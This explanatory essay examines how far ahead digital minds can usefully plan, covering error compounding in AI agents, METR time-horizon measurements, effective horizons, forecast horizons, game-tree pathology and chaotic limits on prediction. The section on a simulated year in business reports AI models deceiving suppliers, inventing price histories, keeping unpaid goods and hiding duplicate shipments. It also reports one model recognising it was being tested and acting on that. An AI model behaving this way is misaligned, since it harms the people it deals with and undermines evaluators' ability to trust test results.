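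Having too much to do at once may affect reliability more than having worked for a long time. *An integrative review on unveiling the causes and effects of decision fatigue* includes research on 605,835 earnings forecasts by financial analysts, which were less accurate when an analyst issued many in a day. An analyst who issues many forecasts may be tired, but also has less time for each one. In a working draft on emergency departments, Handel reports that the same doctor admits 28% more patients under the heaviest mental load than under the lightest, for the same kind of patient. *‘Decision fatigue’ in hospitalists*, in Today's Hospitalist, reports that the number of patients may be a bigger problem for doctors on hospital wards than the number of days worked. A digital mind could relieve this overload by thinking faster or running more copies of itself, but a hospital could also relieve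 it by hiring another doctor.

### Sleep loss

Lack of sleep has much clearer effects. In 2010 Julian Lim and David Dinges combined the results of 147 cognitive tests, from 70 articles, on people who had gone up to two days without sleep. Lapses of attention on simple tasks got worse by 0.78 standard deviations, while the accuracy of reasoning fell by only 0.13, which was not statistically significant. Smaller losses of sleep also add up. In an experiment published in 2003, Hans Van Dongen and colleagues restricted some of their 48 volunteers to four or six hours in bed a night for two weeks. By the end, these volunteers did as badly on some tests as people who had missed one or two whole nights, and were largely unaware of how much they had declined.

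These results matter a good deal for watching a radar screen all night, but less for choosing a port site, which depends on reasoning and which a planner can reconsider after a night's sleep. Lost time is probably the larger effect of fatigue on long-term planning. A person who works 1,800 hours a year is working for about a fifth of the year's 8,760 hours, so a tireless mind of the same speed could do nearly five times as much. An institution can make up the difference by employing five people, although they will spend some of their time keeping each other informed.

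### How errors accumulate

A language model doesn't tire. Its weights stay the same throughout a job, but the record it works from changes. An AI agent is a program that has a model choose an action, adds the result to a running record, and then has the model choose again. A mistake in the record can become a premise for everything that follows. The record may also outgrow the context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once, and the program then has to delete or summarise the older parts. After a thousand actions, the original goal may be only a few lines in a record that is mostly about something else.

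In 2025, Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson had language models run a simulated vending machine. Every model failed in some runs. Models misread delivery schedules, forgot what they had ordered, or went off on tangents from which they rarely returned. These failures were not clearly related to when the context window filled up, so more memory alone would probably not have prevented them.

The simple model behind Barak and Edelman's argument about distant rewards also fits these failures. If each step succeeds with probability *p* and a single error ruins the task, a task of *n* steps succeeds with probability *p*ⁿ. At 99.9% reliability per step, a 1,000-step task has a 37% chance of success, and a 10,000-step task has a chance of about one in 22,000.

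An agent can fail much less often if it checks its work. If it makes an error on a fraction *q* of its steps but repairs a fraction *c* of those errors before they do damage, only a fraction *q*(1 − *c*) of its steps cause damage. The table shows the results for an agent that makes one error per thousand steps.

| Errors caught and repaired | Success over 1,000 steps | Success over 10,000 steps |
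|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 0.005% |
| 90% | 90% | 37% |
| 99% | 99% | 90% |

An agent that catches nine errors in ten can take ten times as many steps at the same risk of an uncaught error, but it has to catch them while they can still be undone. That is easy in programming, where tests are quick and earlier versions are saved. But planners usually discover that a port is in the wrong place only years after it was built. Checking also does little good if the checker makes the same mistake, as a copy of the same model may well do.

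The simple model is also too pessimistic because few plans fail at the first error. A port can survive a late delivery of cranes and many badly written contracts. Over fifty years, the errors that matter most are the few that shape the rest of the plan.

### How long a task AI systems can finish

The most widely used measurements of AI performance on long tasks come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a system's 50% time horizon as the length of task it is expected to complete with 50% probability, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. AI agents are typically several times faster than that on the tasks they complete. METR's tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and automatic scoring.

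| System | METR's listing | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | April 2025 | About 1 hour 50 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | About 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | About 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | About a working week |

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the source of the figure for o3, found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. It attributed the growth mainly to greater reliability and better adaptation to mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use. This fits the arithmetic of checking, in which a system that catches a slightly larger share of its errors can complete much longer tasks.

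The estimates have become less precise as the tasks have got longer. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives the two Claude figures, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. The test has few very long tasks, and nobody has timed a person doing many of them, so those human times are guesses. METR has since added longer tasks, but the full title of its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), includes the warning that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The figure of a working week for GPT-6 Astra comes from press coverage of that update, in Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), which also gives a doubling time of 3.6 months. If that pace continued, a horizon of 40 hours would grow to a working year of 2,000 hours in about 20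 months.

Most uses require a system to succeed more than half the time. In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord suggested a simple way to estimate a system's horizon at higher success rates. His method assumes that the system has the same chance of failing in each further minute of a task, where the task's length is the time a human would need to do it. The chance of success then halves each time the task gets longer by *T*, the 50% horizon, so the chance of completing a task of length *t* is 0.5^(*t*/*T*). The 80% horizon is about a third of *T*, and the 99% horizon is about a seventieth. A system with a 50% horizon of 40 hours would have an 80% horizon of about 13 hours and a 99% horizon of about 35 minutes.

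Ord's account roughly matched METR's early averages, but results on individual tasks don't look like random errors occurring at a constant rate. METR runs each agent six times on every task. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, close to GPT-5's horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had had an even chance on every attempt, only about 3% of tasks would have come out the same way all six times. Much of the failure therefore seems to come from tasks the model can't do at all, where another attempt won't help but a better model might.

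Task length is also an imperfect guide to difficulty for AI systems. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take humans 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for the systems than tasks that take two minutes. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily with the logarithm of human time. Increasing the horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. A constant chance of failure per minute can't easily explain why difficulty barely rose between two and 30 minutes.

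A system's task time horizon neither limits how far ahead it can plan nor shows that it can judge the distant future well. Choosing the site for a port might take a team a few months, though the consequences last for decades. METR's tasks also have little in common with that work. The agents it tests do worse on messier tasks, and worse still when people judge the whole result instead of relying on an automatic test. When Epoch AI, a research organisation, tried six models on its own staff's work, none met the standard it expects of an employee. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that the six included the two models with the highest scores on Epoch's general index of AI capabilities.

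### A simulated year in business

Some tests come closer to measuring planning, because an agent must run a business and live with its earlier decisions. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a model starts with $500 and a simulated vending machine, and is scored on its bank balance after a simulated year. It has to find suppliers, negotiate by email, set prices and handle complaints. GPT-6 Astra leads with an average of $15,515. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (September 2026) reported averages of $14,428 for GPT-6 Sol, $10,537 for Grok 4.7 and $9,235 for Claude Opus 5.5, which made less than the older Claude Opus 5 ($11,182).

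The best models can now keep a small business going for a simulated year, a clear advance on the collapses of 2025. The ranking compares models with each other, so the scores don't show that they would beat a human shopkeeper. Running a vending machine also takes little foresight, because sales figures arrive every day and a model can try a price, see what happens and change it. A simulated year tests whether an agent stays organised, which is closer to endurance than to long-term judgement.

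The more generally capable model doesn't always win. Claude Fable 5.2 came only 12th at running a simulated vending machine for a year, according to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news report. It recognised that it was being tested and recalled a paper describing how the simulation sets demand. It suspected a trap when a supplier went out of business, and treated customers' complaints as test questions. It also placed small orders, so it missed the wholesale discount, and it bargained weakly. Some of its suspicions were correct, because the simulation does include dishonest suppliers. But a planner that doubts its surroundings are real may be too cautious to do well in them.

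Some of the profits came from cheating. Andon Labs found that Opus 5.5 invented price histories and misled suppliers about terms they had agreed, while GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for. Grok 4.7 made it a written policy to hide duplicate shipments. Real suppliers who noticed could refuse to deliver or sue, so tactics that raise a balance over one simulated year might ruin a business that needs the same partners for fifty years.

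Agents have done worse with real businesses so far. For Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses, with $1,000 per business and no human help. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that all fifteen lost money. GPT-6.2 Astra lost the least, an average of $89 per business, and sold nothing. One business, which printed same-day funeral programmes, made two sales and lost $503. But few human founders make a profit in their first three days, so the result is better evidence about how hard it is to find customers quickly than about whether the agents could run a company for years.

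### What faster thinking buys

A mind that runs 100 times faster than a person gets 100 days of thought in each calendar day. This is most valuable when thinking is the slowest part of the work, as in proving a theorem or writing a program. If a shipping line offers a port a contract and wants an answer tomorrow, the fast mind can also spend the equivalent of three months on the port's reply.

The gain is much smaller when the work has to wait for outside events. If a project requires *t* years of thought and *w* years of waiting, a mind that thinks *s* times faster finishes it in *t*/*s* + *w* years. Suppose a new port needs two years of thought and eight years of surveys, negotiations and construction. A human team takes ten years. A mind that thinks 100 times faster takes 8.02 years, and one that thinks 1,000 times faster finishes less than a week sooner than that.

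During those eight years of waiting, the fast mind has the equivalent of 800 years to plan for the possible survey results, so it can act on the actual result the day it arrives. The later centuries of thought will probably add less than the first few months, though, because it soon runs out of questions it can answer without new information.

A mind that thinks faster also makes mistakes more often. If it makes one serious error per year of thinking, it makes one every three or four days when it runs at 100 times human speed. It still has as much thinking time per error to find them, and it can find the ones that show up as contradictions or bad arithmetic. But if it is wrong about how many ships will come, it has to wait and see how many do.

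## When looking further ahead improves a decision

A mind with centuries of thinking time could plan much further ahead than a port authority does. Whether it should do so depends on how good its model of the world is. An agent with a rough model often makes better decisions by ignoring the distant future, even if it cares a great deal about that future.

### The effective horizon

In the standard mathematical account, a planner predicts the rewards that would follow from each action, adds them up, and picks the action with the largest total. Before adding, it multiplies a reward *t* steps away by γ*ᵗ*, where γ (gamma) is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. The total is *r*₀ + γ*r*₁ + γ²*r*₂ + … For a planner that discounts at a yearly rate *r*, γ is 1/(1 + *r*).

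If every reward is 1, the total comes to 1/(1 − γ), which is called the effective horizon. It is 10 steps when γ is 0.9 and 100 steps when γ is 0.99. An annual discount rate of 3% gives an effective horizon of about 34 years, and 7% gives about 15. Rewards beyond the horizon still carry a little over a third of the total weight.

A planner can choose its actions using a lower discount factor than others use to score the results. This can help if the planner's model is imperfect, but with a perfect model it can only hurt the planner or make no difference.

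### How model error compounds

Model error is the difference between how an agent expects the world to respond and how it does respond. Each prediction starts from the one before, so a model that wrongly predicts a new terminal will also predict traffic for it. If a model puts 1% of the probability in the wrong place at every step, the predicted and true futures could overlap by as little as 90% after ten steps (0.99¹⁰) and 37% after a hundred.

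Choosing between plans can magnify the effect of a model's errors. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) describes how planners exploit these errors by picking plans that succeed only inside the model. The paper lists several partial remedies for compounding error, but none that eliminates it. If a planner compares 100 equally good plans and its estimates have independent errors, the plan it picks will look about 2.5 standard deviations better than it is. With a million plans, the figure is about 4.9. A faster mind can compare more plans, so it has more chances to be misled by its own errors. It will also tend to favour the plans it understands worst, because its estimates of those plans vary most.

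Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, give the standard limit on the damage. Let every reward lie between 0 and 1, and let the model be wrong by at most ε*ᴿ* about any reward. Let ε*ᵀ* be the largest total difference between the true and predicted probabilities of the next state. (Misplacing 1% of the probability gives an ε*ᵀ* of 0.02, because one state gets too much and another too little.) For any policy, meaning a rule for what to do in each situation, the error in its predicted total is at most

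ε*ᴿ*/(1 − γ) + γε*ᵀ*/(2(1 − γ)²).

An agent that follows the best policy according to its model can lose up to twice that much compared with the best policy in the real world:

loss ≤ 2ε*ᴿ*/(1 − γ) + γε*ᵀ*/(1 − γ)².

The part of the limit that comes from wrong predictions about the next state grows with the square of the effective horizon, because a longer horizon gives the model more steps at which to go wrong and each wrong step can reduce more of the later rewards. The total available reward also grows, so the limit as a share of that total rises roughly in proportion to the horizon.

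The table shows the largest possible error in the predicted total reward for a model that predicts every reward correctly but misplaces 1% of the probability at each step.

| Effective horizon | Largest possible total reward | Standard limit on the error | Lobel and Parr's limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | 10 | 0.9 | 0.83 |
| 100 steps | 100 | 99 | 49.7 |
| 1,000 steps | 1,000 | 9,990 | 909 |

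At 1,000 steps, the standard limit is ten times the most the agent could earn, because its proof adds another 1% of misplaced probability at every step, even when no correctly placed probability is left. Lobel and Parr keep track of how much is left, and they construct an example in which the error equals their limit. Both limits describe the worst case, and many errors in a real model would cancel out or make no difference to the decision.

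A different result suggests that long horizons are less of an obstacle to learning. In *Is Long Horizon Reinforcement Learning More Difficult Than Short Horizon Reinforcement Learning?*, Wang et al. (2020) proved that the number of practice runs an agent needs grows only with the logarithm of the horizon. Their proof applies to problems with finitely many states and actions, where the total reward is scaled to lie between 0 and 1. But each practice run covers the whole horizon, so learning from fifty-year plans would still be very slow.

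### Planning over less time than the goal covers

In *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) explained why a short horizon can work better for an agent that has learned its model from little data. Their agent counts what happened after each action, treats the resulting frequencies as the true probabilities, and computes the best policy. It plans with one discount factor, and the experimenters score its policy in the real problem with a higher one.

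The explanation resembles overfitting in statistics. A flexible curve can pass through ten noisy data points exactly and then miss the eleventh badly, because it has fitted the noise. A straight line may predict better because it has less freedom to fit noise. In planning, the horizon controls this freedom. An agent with γ = 0 considers only the next reward, so if it knows the rewards, just one policy can look best to it, whatever it believes about the rest of the future. As γ rises, more policies could look best under some beliefs. With ten states and two actions there are 1,024 policies, and Jiang and colleagues proved that at least 256 of them can look best when γ is close enough to 1. An agent with little data may then pick one that looks good only by chance.

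They also proved a limit on the loss. Write *H* for the horizon the agent plans over, *H*\* for the longer one used in scoring, and *R* for the largest possible reward. With probability at least 1 − δ, the loss is at most

*R*(*H*\* − *H*) + 2*RH*² √(ln(2*SAN*/δ)/(2*n*)).

Here *n* is the number of times the agent has tried each action in each state, *S* and *A* are the numbers of states and actions, and *N* is the number of policies that could look best at horizon *H*. As *H* rises, the loss from ignoring later rewards falls, while the loss from planning with a poor model grows at least as fast as *H*². More data reduces only the second loss. If *N* stays fixed, the horizon that minimises the total loss is proportional to the square root of *n*, so planning ten times further ahead takes a hundred times as much data. That ratio comes from a worst-case formula, and real problems may need less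 extra data.

Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 random problems, each with ten states and two actions, and scored every policy with a discount factor of γ = 0.99. The agent learned from 5, 10, 20 or 50 sequences of ten random actions, with 1,000 data sets for each problem and each amount of data. Longer horizons always looked better inside the learned model, but in the real problem lengthening the horizon helped up to a point and then hurt. Even with the most data, the best discount factor averaged below 0.65, an effective horizon of less than three steps, compared with 100 for scoring. The best discount factor rose with the amount of data, on average and in almost every individual problem.

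These random problems favour short horizons. Each action could lead to any of five of the ten states, so its effects faded within a few steps. In *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning*, Jiang, Singh and Tewari studied which features of a problem limit the loss from looking only a short way ahead with an accurate model. One is how much actions affect which state comes next. If they have no effect, an agent that considers only the next reward loses nothing. The site of a port affects what its owners can do for decades, so ignoring those decades could be expensive.

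Extra thinking can also lengthen the best planning horizon when the agent has a perfect model but too little time to explore it. In another of the 2015 experiments, a program planned a route for a robot collecting rock samples by simulating possible futures. The best planning depth was modest with 5,000 simulated futures per decision, and it increased as that number rose to 20,000 and then 100,000. A fast digital mind would benefit in the same way wherever it had an accurate simulator. If its simulator was wrong about how shipping lines behave, more simulations would make its answer more precise but wouldn't correct the error.

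The agent can use its data to choose a good horizon without knowing it beforehand. Jiang and colleagues split the data into three parts, planned with two of them at various horizons, and checked each policy against the third. The horizon chosen this way did nearly as well as the best fixed one at every amount of data tested, while no single fixed horizon did well at all of them.

### Later evidence

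Other researchers have confirmed the main result and worked out when it applies. Amit, Meir and Ciosek (2020), in *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning*, showed that for several learning methods, lowering the discount factor is equivalent to adding an explicit penalty against overfitting. How much this helps depends on the amount and kind of data. *POMRL* (2022) found that the best horizon gets longer when the agent has more data or starts with accurate prior knowledge. Lefebvre and Durand (2024), in *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability*, found that short horizons may help most when the agent can't see the full state of the world, as is usual when planning a port. They also note that in a problem with finitely many states and actions, once the discount factor is high enough, giving the future more weight no longer changes the best policy.

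Robotics and control programs mostly look a short way ahead. *HaM-World* (2026) varied how many steps a planner looked ahead in four simulated control tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart. The planner did best when it looked between 6 and 14 steps ahead. At 20 steps, results on three of the tasks were 9% to 86% worse than at the planner's usual six, and planning took three to five times as long. In *Agent Planning Benchmark* (2026), every language model tested chose correct actions less often when it had to plan three steps ahead instead of one.

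Better prediction doesn't always produce better plans either. *Compositional Planning with Jumpy World Models* (2026) describes a training method that made long-range predictions more accurate but raised planning success by only about 5%. Accuracy improved most beyond 200 steps, but the planner looked only 50 to 100 steps ahead. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) compared three trained models on one navigation task, and the model that was worst at predicting the next step was by far the best for long plans. This comparison is too small to establish a general rule, and the models also differed in how much of the past they used.

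The strongest evidence for long horizons comes from *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2025). Its agent learns from a fixed set of recorded data and routinely plans 64 to 512 steps ahead, while versions with short horizons fail. Unlike Jiang's short-horizon agent, which gives little weight to anything far away, these versions keep a high discount factor and use a single estimate for the value of everything beyond their last predicted step. That estimate tends to be much too optimistic. At γ = 0.99, it has 90% of its full weight when the agent plans ten steps ahead, but only 8% when it plans 256 steps ahead.

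Ni and colleagues' agent also estimates how uncertain its predictions are. It trains several models on the same data and stops predicting when they disagree too much, so it looks far ahead in familiar situations and only a short way in unfamiliar ones. Across 33 data sets it roughly matched the leading cautious methods, and on seven it beat the best previous results. The right horizon can vary from one part of a problem to another. For example, a port planner might project the wear on a quay wall for fifty years but a competitor's prices for only two.

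### When later information can't change today's choice

Even a perfect forecast of the distant future would sometimes be useless for the decision at hand. Harvey Wagner and Thomson Whitin proved a result of this kind about when a firm should restock, in *Dynamic Version of the Economic Lot Size Model* (1958).

Suppose a port buys spare parts for its cranes. Each delivery costs $1,000 however many parts it contains, and storing a part costs $10 a month. If the port will need 120 parts in month five, keeping them in store from month four would cost at least $1,200. It should therefore place a new order in month five, whatever happens afterwards, and let its stock run out just before. The best orders for months one to four depend only on what the port needs in those months, so knowing its needs in year ten would not change them.

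The theorem covers less obvious cases too. *Comments on "Dynamic Version of the Economic Lot Size Model"* (Wagner, 2004) gives the example of a firm planning for 50 periods. If the best plan for the first 5 periods alone includes an order in period 5, the best orders for periods 1 to 4 don't depend on demand in periods 6 to 50. Period 5 is then a forecast horizon, meaning that information about later periods can't affect the first decisions.

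Forecast horizons in restocking problems are usually short. Federgruen and Tzur, in *Minimal Forecast Horizons and a New Planning Procedure* (1994), solved 435 randomly generated problems, and the typical forecast horizon covered only two or three orders. It tended to be shorter when costs and demand varied more, because a very cheap or very busy period is a good time to order almost regardless of what comes later. Lundin and Morton, in *Planning Horizons for the Dynamic Lot Size Model* (1975), found exact horizons of Wagner and Whitin's kind in only a small share of problems, even when they looked 500 periods ahead, but with an improved method they always found at least an approximate horizon. When costs and demand are steady, the approximate horizon is about five ordering cycles away.

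Researchers have since looked for forecast horizons in many other problems. *Forecast, Solution, and Rolling Horizons in Operations Management Problems* (2002), a bibliography, classifies more than 200 papers, including some on replacing machines and expanding capacity. *Mapping High-Performance Regions in Battery Scheduling* (2026) applies a similar idea to operating a battery. Beyond a certain point, looking further ahead earns the operator no more profit, even when the forecasts are perfect.

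In restocking problems like these, a digital mind with perfect foresight would have no advantage over a clerk who could see as far as the forecast horizon, the point beyond which later events don't change the best decision now. But restocking is unusual because the past stops mattering whenever the shelves are empty. A coastline doesn't become empty again once a port is built, so the choice of site may have no forecast horizon within the life of the port.

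### When deeper search makes play worse

Board games remove one source of error, because a program knows exactly what each move does. But it doesn't have time to follow every line of play to the end. Instead, it looks a certain number of moves ahead, gives each resulting position a rough score, and works backwards, assuming that each player will pick the best available move. Chess programs that used this procedure, called minimax, played better the deeper they searched.

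Around 1980, Dana Nau, Donald Beal and Judea Pearl began to analyse games in which deeper search makes decisions worse. *Pathology on Game Trees* (Nau, 1980) showed that infinitely many such games exist. *Pathology on Game Trees Revisited, and an Alternative to Minimaxing* (Nau, 1983) compared two artificial games with the same moves. Players take turns dividing a board and discarding all but one piece, until a single square decides the winner. In the random version, each square is a win or a loss independently of the others. In the gradual version, a position's strength changes a little with each move, so neighbouring positions are similar.

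The table shows how often a program preferred a winning move to a losing one, with five options per turn and seven moves left. Guessing would be right half the time.

| Moves searched | Random version | Gradual version |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59.4% | 96.9% |
| 3 | 55.9% | 99.2% |
| 5 | 53.8% | 99.8% |
| 6 | 100% | 100% |

At six moves, the program is close enough to the end for its scores to be exact. In the random version, deeper search before that point brings it closer to guessing. At each level, minimax picks the highest or lowest of several rough scores, and an extreme score is often an error. After a few levels, good and bad moves get much the same scores. Nau proved that under certain conditions, in games with enough options per turn, deeper search makes all moves increasingly likely to tie.

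Chess mostly avoids this problem because a single move usually changes a position only a little, as in the gradual version. Games can also end early, for example by checkmate, and the program scores those endings exactly. Pearl found that in one class of games, deeper search helped only if the scoring error fell by more than half with each extra move of depth, but that adding early endings at random removed the problem. Detailed scores also help. *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Nguyen and Ramanujan, 2022) summarises later research as showing that the problem is worst when each turn offers many options, neighbouring positions differ greatly in value, and the scores take only a few distinct values.

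Even in chess, looking further ahead can make a decision worse. In *When is it better not to look ahead?*, Nau, Luštrek and colleagues (2010) tested two chess endgames, the board game kalah and a sliding-tile puzzle, and found situations where this happened in all three games. The puzzle has no opponent, so the problem isn't limited to competitive games. Nguyen and Ramanujan proved that it can also occur in Monte Carlo tree search, the method behind the Go program AlphaGo, if the program spreads its effort too evenly over good and bad moves, even when it scores positions perfectly.

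The AI chief executive that Barak and Edelman imagine would face a similar problem with its long strategies. If similar plans mostly lead to similar results, as in chess, looking further ahead should help. If a small change in one rival's response would reverse the outcome, and the system can't judge the final positions well, it might do better with a shorter search.

### Planning again

A planner can often avoid long predictions by acting, observing the result and making a new plan. The planners in *HaM-World* do this at every step, so they don't need accurate predictions twenty steps ahead. Businesses do it too when they plan the next twelve months, carry out the first month, and then plan again with newer forecasts. Wagner notes that with this kind of replanning, an approximate method can do better than one that finds the optimal plan for each twelve-month period.

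Suppose a port wants its capacity to match demand over ten years. Demand moves up or down at random each year, with a variance of 1, and the cost of a mismatch is the square of the gap. An ordinary planner can't predict any of the changes. A far-sighted planner can predict half the variance of every change, however distant. The table gives the expected total cost for each planner.

| How soon the port can adjust capacity | Ordinary planner | Far-sighted planner | Value of foresight |
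|---|---|---|---|
| Every year | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| After five years of building work | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| Never, once it sets a ten-year schedule | 55 | 27.5 | 27.5 |

An ordinary planner who adjusts every year has a cost of 10, compared with 27.5 for a far-sighted planner who commits to a schedule at the start. Frequent correction makes up for a large difference in foresight. But when new capacity takes five years to build, planners have to anticipate five years of changes with each decision, and foresight is worth four times as much.

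Revising plans also has drawbacks. Suppliers and customers make arrangements that depend on the existing plan, and Federgruen and Tzur discuss the "nervousness" of schedules that change every time the planner reviews them. A shipping line that has signed a lease for one terminal won't want a new plan every month. Revising a plan also requires useful new information, which can take decades to arrive after a decision about where to build.

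Foresight is more valuable when a choice is hard to reverse. The Swedish navy could build ships of steel when it no longer wanted oak, so its mistaken forecast cost little more than the planting. New York, however, could not recover the money it had spent on its piers. Planners can sometimes make foresight less valuable by keeping a choice open, as Singapore does by building Tuas in phases.

Suppose a container port costs $100 million to build. It will bring in $200 million if container shipping becomes dominant, which has a 40% chance, and nothing otherwise. All amounts are in today's money. Building now loses $20 million on average, so a planner who can't tell what will happen doesn't build, and gains nothing. A planner who knew the outcome would build only when it paid, and would gain $40 million on average.

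Now suppose the planner without foresight can reserve the land for $10 million and decide in ten years, when the outcome is clear. The delay reduces the payoff from $200 million to $180 million. This planner gains 0.4 × (180 − 100) − 10, or $22 million on average, so perfect foresight adds only $18 million. If nobody can reserve the land and a rival would build on it within ten years, the planner can't wait, and foresight is worth the full $40 million.

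## What chaos rules out

Foresight matters most when a choice is hard to reverse, but no planner can have much foresight on some questions. In a chaotic system, tiny errors grow exponentially, so a planner that knows the rules exactly but the starting state only approximately will eventually be unable to predict what the system will do. That can take about a second in a pinball machine, weeks in the atmosphere and a hundred million years in the solar system.

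### Why precision buys so little time

The Lyapunov time, *T*, is the time in which a small error grows by a factor of about 2.7 (the number *e*). An initial error δ₀ becomes δ₀*e*^(*t*/*T*) after a time *t*. If the planner can tolerate an error of Δ, its forecast is useful until

*t* = *T* × ln(Δ/δ₀).

How far ahead a planner can predict a chaotic system grows with the logarithm of its precision, so each tenfold gain in precision adds about 2.3 Lyapunov times. If the Lyapunov time is one year and the planner can tolerate an error 100 times its present measurement error, it can predict 4.6 years ahead. Measuring ten times more precisely extends this to 6.9 years, and another tenfold gain extends it to 9.2. To predict fifty years ahead, the planner would have to measure about 50 billion billion times more precisely than now.

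Extra thinking doesn't make measurements more accurate. Chaos would therefore still limit how far ahead a digital mind could predict, even with a flawless model, if it had the same instruments as its human rivals.

Heninger (2023) works through a simple case in *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*. Three disks, each 2 centimetres in radius, stand 5 centimetres apart in a triangle on a flat, frictionless table. A ball bounces among them. Two balls on slightly different paths hit a disk at slightly different points, and because the disk is curved, they leave in different directions. If the gap between the paths is *d* and the radius is *R*, the new directions differ by an angle of at least 2*d*/*R*. The balls then travel at least a distance *L* to the next disk, so the gap there is at least 2*Ld*/*R*, which for these disks is five times the original gap.

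After 12 bounces, an uncertainty the size of an atom has grown by a factor of 5¹², to 2.4 centimetres. A ball that was expected to hit the middle of a disk could miss it.

| Precision of the starting position | Bounces until the uncertainty reaches 2 cm |
|---|---|
| A tenth of a millimetre | 3.3 |
| A ten-thousandth of a millimetre | 7.6 |
| The width of an atom | 11.9 |

In each row, the ball's position is known a thousand times more precisely than in the row above, but this adds only about four bounces. Heninger argues that no intelligence could predict more than 12 bounces, because Heisenberg's uncertainty principle prevents anyone from placing the ball more precisely than an atom's width. This overstates the principle's limit, which for an 80-gram ball is roughly ten million times finer. But heat keeps the atoms of the ball and disks moving, and even ten million times more precision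 would add only ten more bounces.

The same formula gives a very different answer for the planets. In 1989 the astronomer Jacques Laskar calculated that the orbits of the inner planets are chaotic, with a Lyapunov time of about five million years. An error of 15 metres in the Earth's position today would grow to 150 million kilometres, the distance to the Sun, in about 115 million years, so nobody can calculate where on its orbit the Earth will be by then. Over a century, however, chaos enlarges the error by only 0.002%, and astronomers can predict eclipses centuries ahead.

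Rock churning in the Earth's mantle may be chaotic too, but AI Impacts thinks its Lyapunov time is unlikely to be less than 100,000 years. The same page gives a Lyapunov time of less than a second for chaotic activity in neurons. So a planner learns very little from knowing that a system is chaotic without an estimate of how fast errors grow.

### The two-week limit on weather

Weather may be harder to predict than the formula implies. In ordinary chaos, a forecaster can predict as far ahead as it likes if it measures precisely enough, even if that is impractical. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz described a system of this kind in 1963. In 1969 he argued that some fluids can be predicted only for a limited time, which "cannot be lengthened by reducing the amplitude of the initial error".

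Lorenz's reason was that errors in small things grow faster than errors in large ones. An error in the position of a low-pressure system doubles in about three days. Errors in the clouds inside it double sooner, and errors in the eddies inside the clouds double sooner still. These small errors then spread to the larger scales.

*The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples* (Palmer, 2024) illustrates the consequence with a weather model that divides the atmosphere into boxes and forecasts well for seven days. Halving the size of the boxes brings smaller motions into the model. If errors in those motions grow twice as fast, the improvement adds only 3.5 days. The next halving adds 1.75 days, and each one after that adds half as much as the one before, so the total approaches a limit of 14 days. In pinball, by contrast, every improvement of a given size adds the same number of bounces.

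When Palmer wrote, nobody had proved that the equations of fluid motion have this property. Critics also doubted Lorenz's 1969 model. *A generalization of Lorenz's model for the predictability of flows* explains that the model used equations for two-dimensional flow but emphasised results for a kind of turbulence that those equations don't fit well. The fixed limit also disappears if the small motions contain little enough energy.

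Most of the evidence for a limit of about two weeks on weather forecasts comes from simulations. In *What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?* (2019), Zhang, Sun and colleagues ran the European weather centre's model from six starting dates, with ten slightly different versions of the atmosphere for each. In one set of runs, the versions differed by as much as forecasters' real uncertainty, and in the other by a tenth of that. Useful forecasts reached about ten days, up from seven days thirty years earlier, and they estimated that cutting the initial error tenfold would add up to five more days.

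One of their near-identical forecasts shows the effect of losing the last of that range. Fifteen days ahead, it predicted that northern Europe would be slightly warmer than normal and most of the United States extremely cold. Instead, northern Europe froze and the United States was close to normal.

Craig and Selz, in *Predictability constraints on medium-range weather prediction*, likewise put the limit about a week beyond what forecasters can do now. Disturbances as small as a butterfly's are not yet the main obstacle. Durran and Gingrich (2014) studied simulations of two winter storms in which the largest initial errors were at the largest scales, and suggested that such errors often limit forecasts. Errors at the smallest scales are thought to become the main limit only once initial errors fall to about a tenth of their present size.

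### Machine-learning tests of the limit

Vonich and Hakim (2025) make the most direct challenge to the two-week limit in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*. They used GraphCast, an AI weather model trained on decades of past weather. For a date in 2020, they ran a forecast from the standard estimate of that day's atmosphere and compared it with the weather that followed. They then calculated which small changes to the starting state would reduce the error, made them, and ran the forecast again. They repeated this many times, first for two-day forecasts and then for longer ones.

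Across 732 starting times, this cut the error at day ten by 86% on average and at least 77% in every case. For 61 of those times, they extended the process to 32 days, and the forecasts stayed useful by the usual standard for 27.5 days. The changes were about as large as the normal uncertainty in estimates of the atmosphere. Vonich and Hakim inferred that errors in small motions may affect large ones only weakly, and that large-scale weather may be predictable for at least a month.

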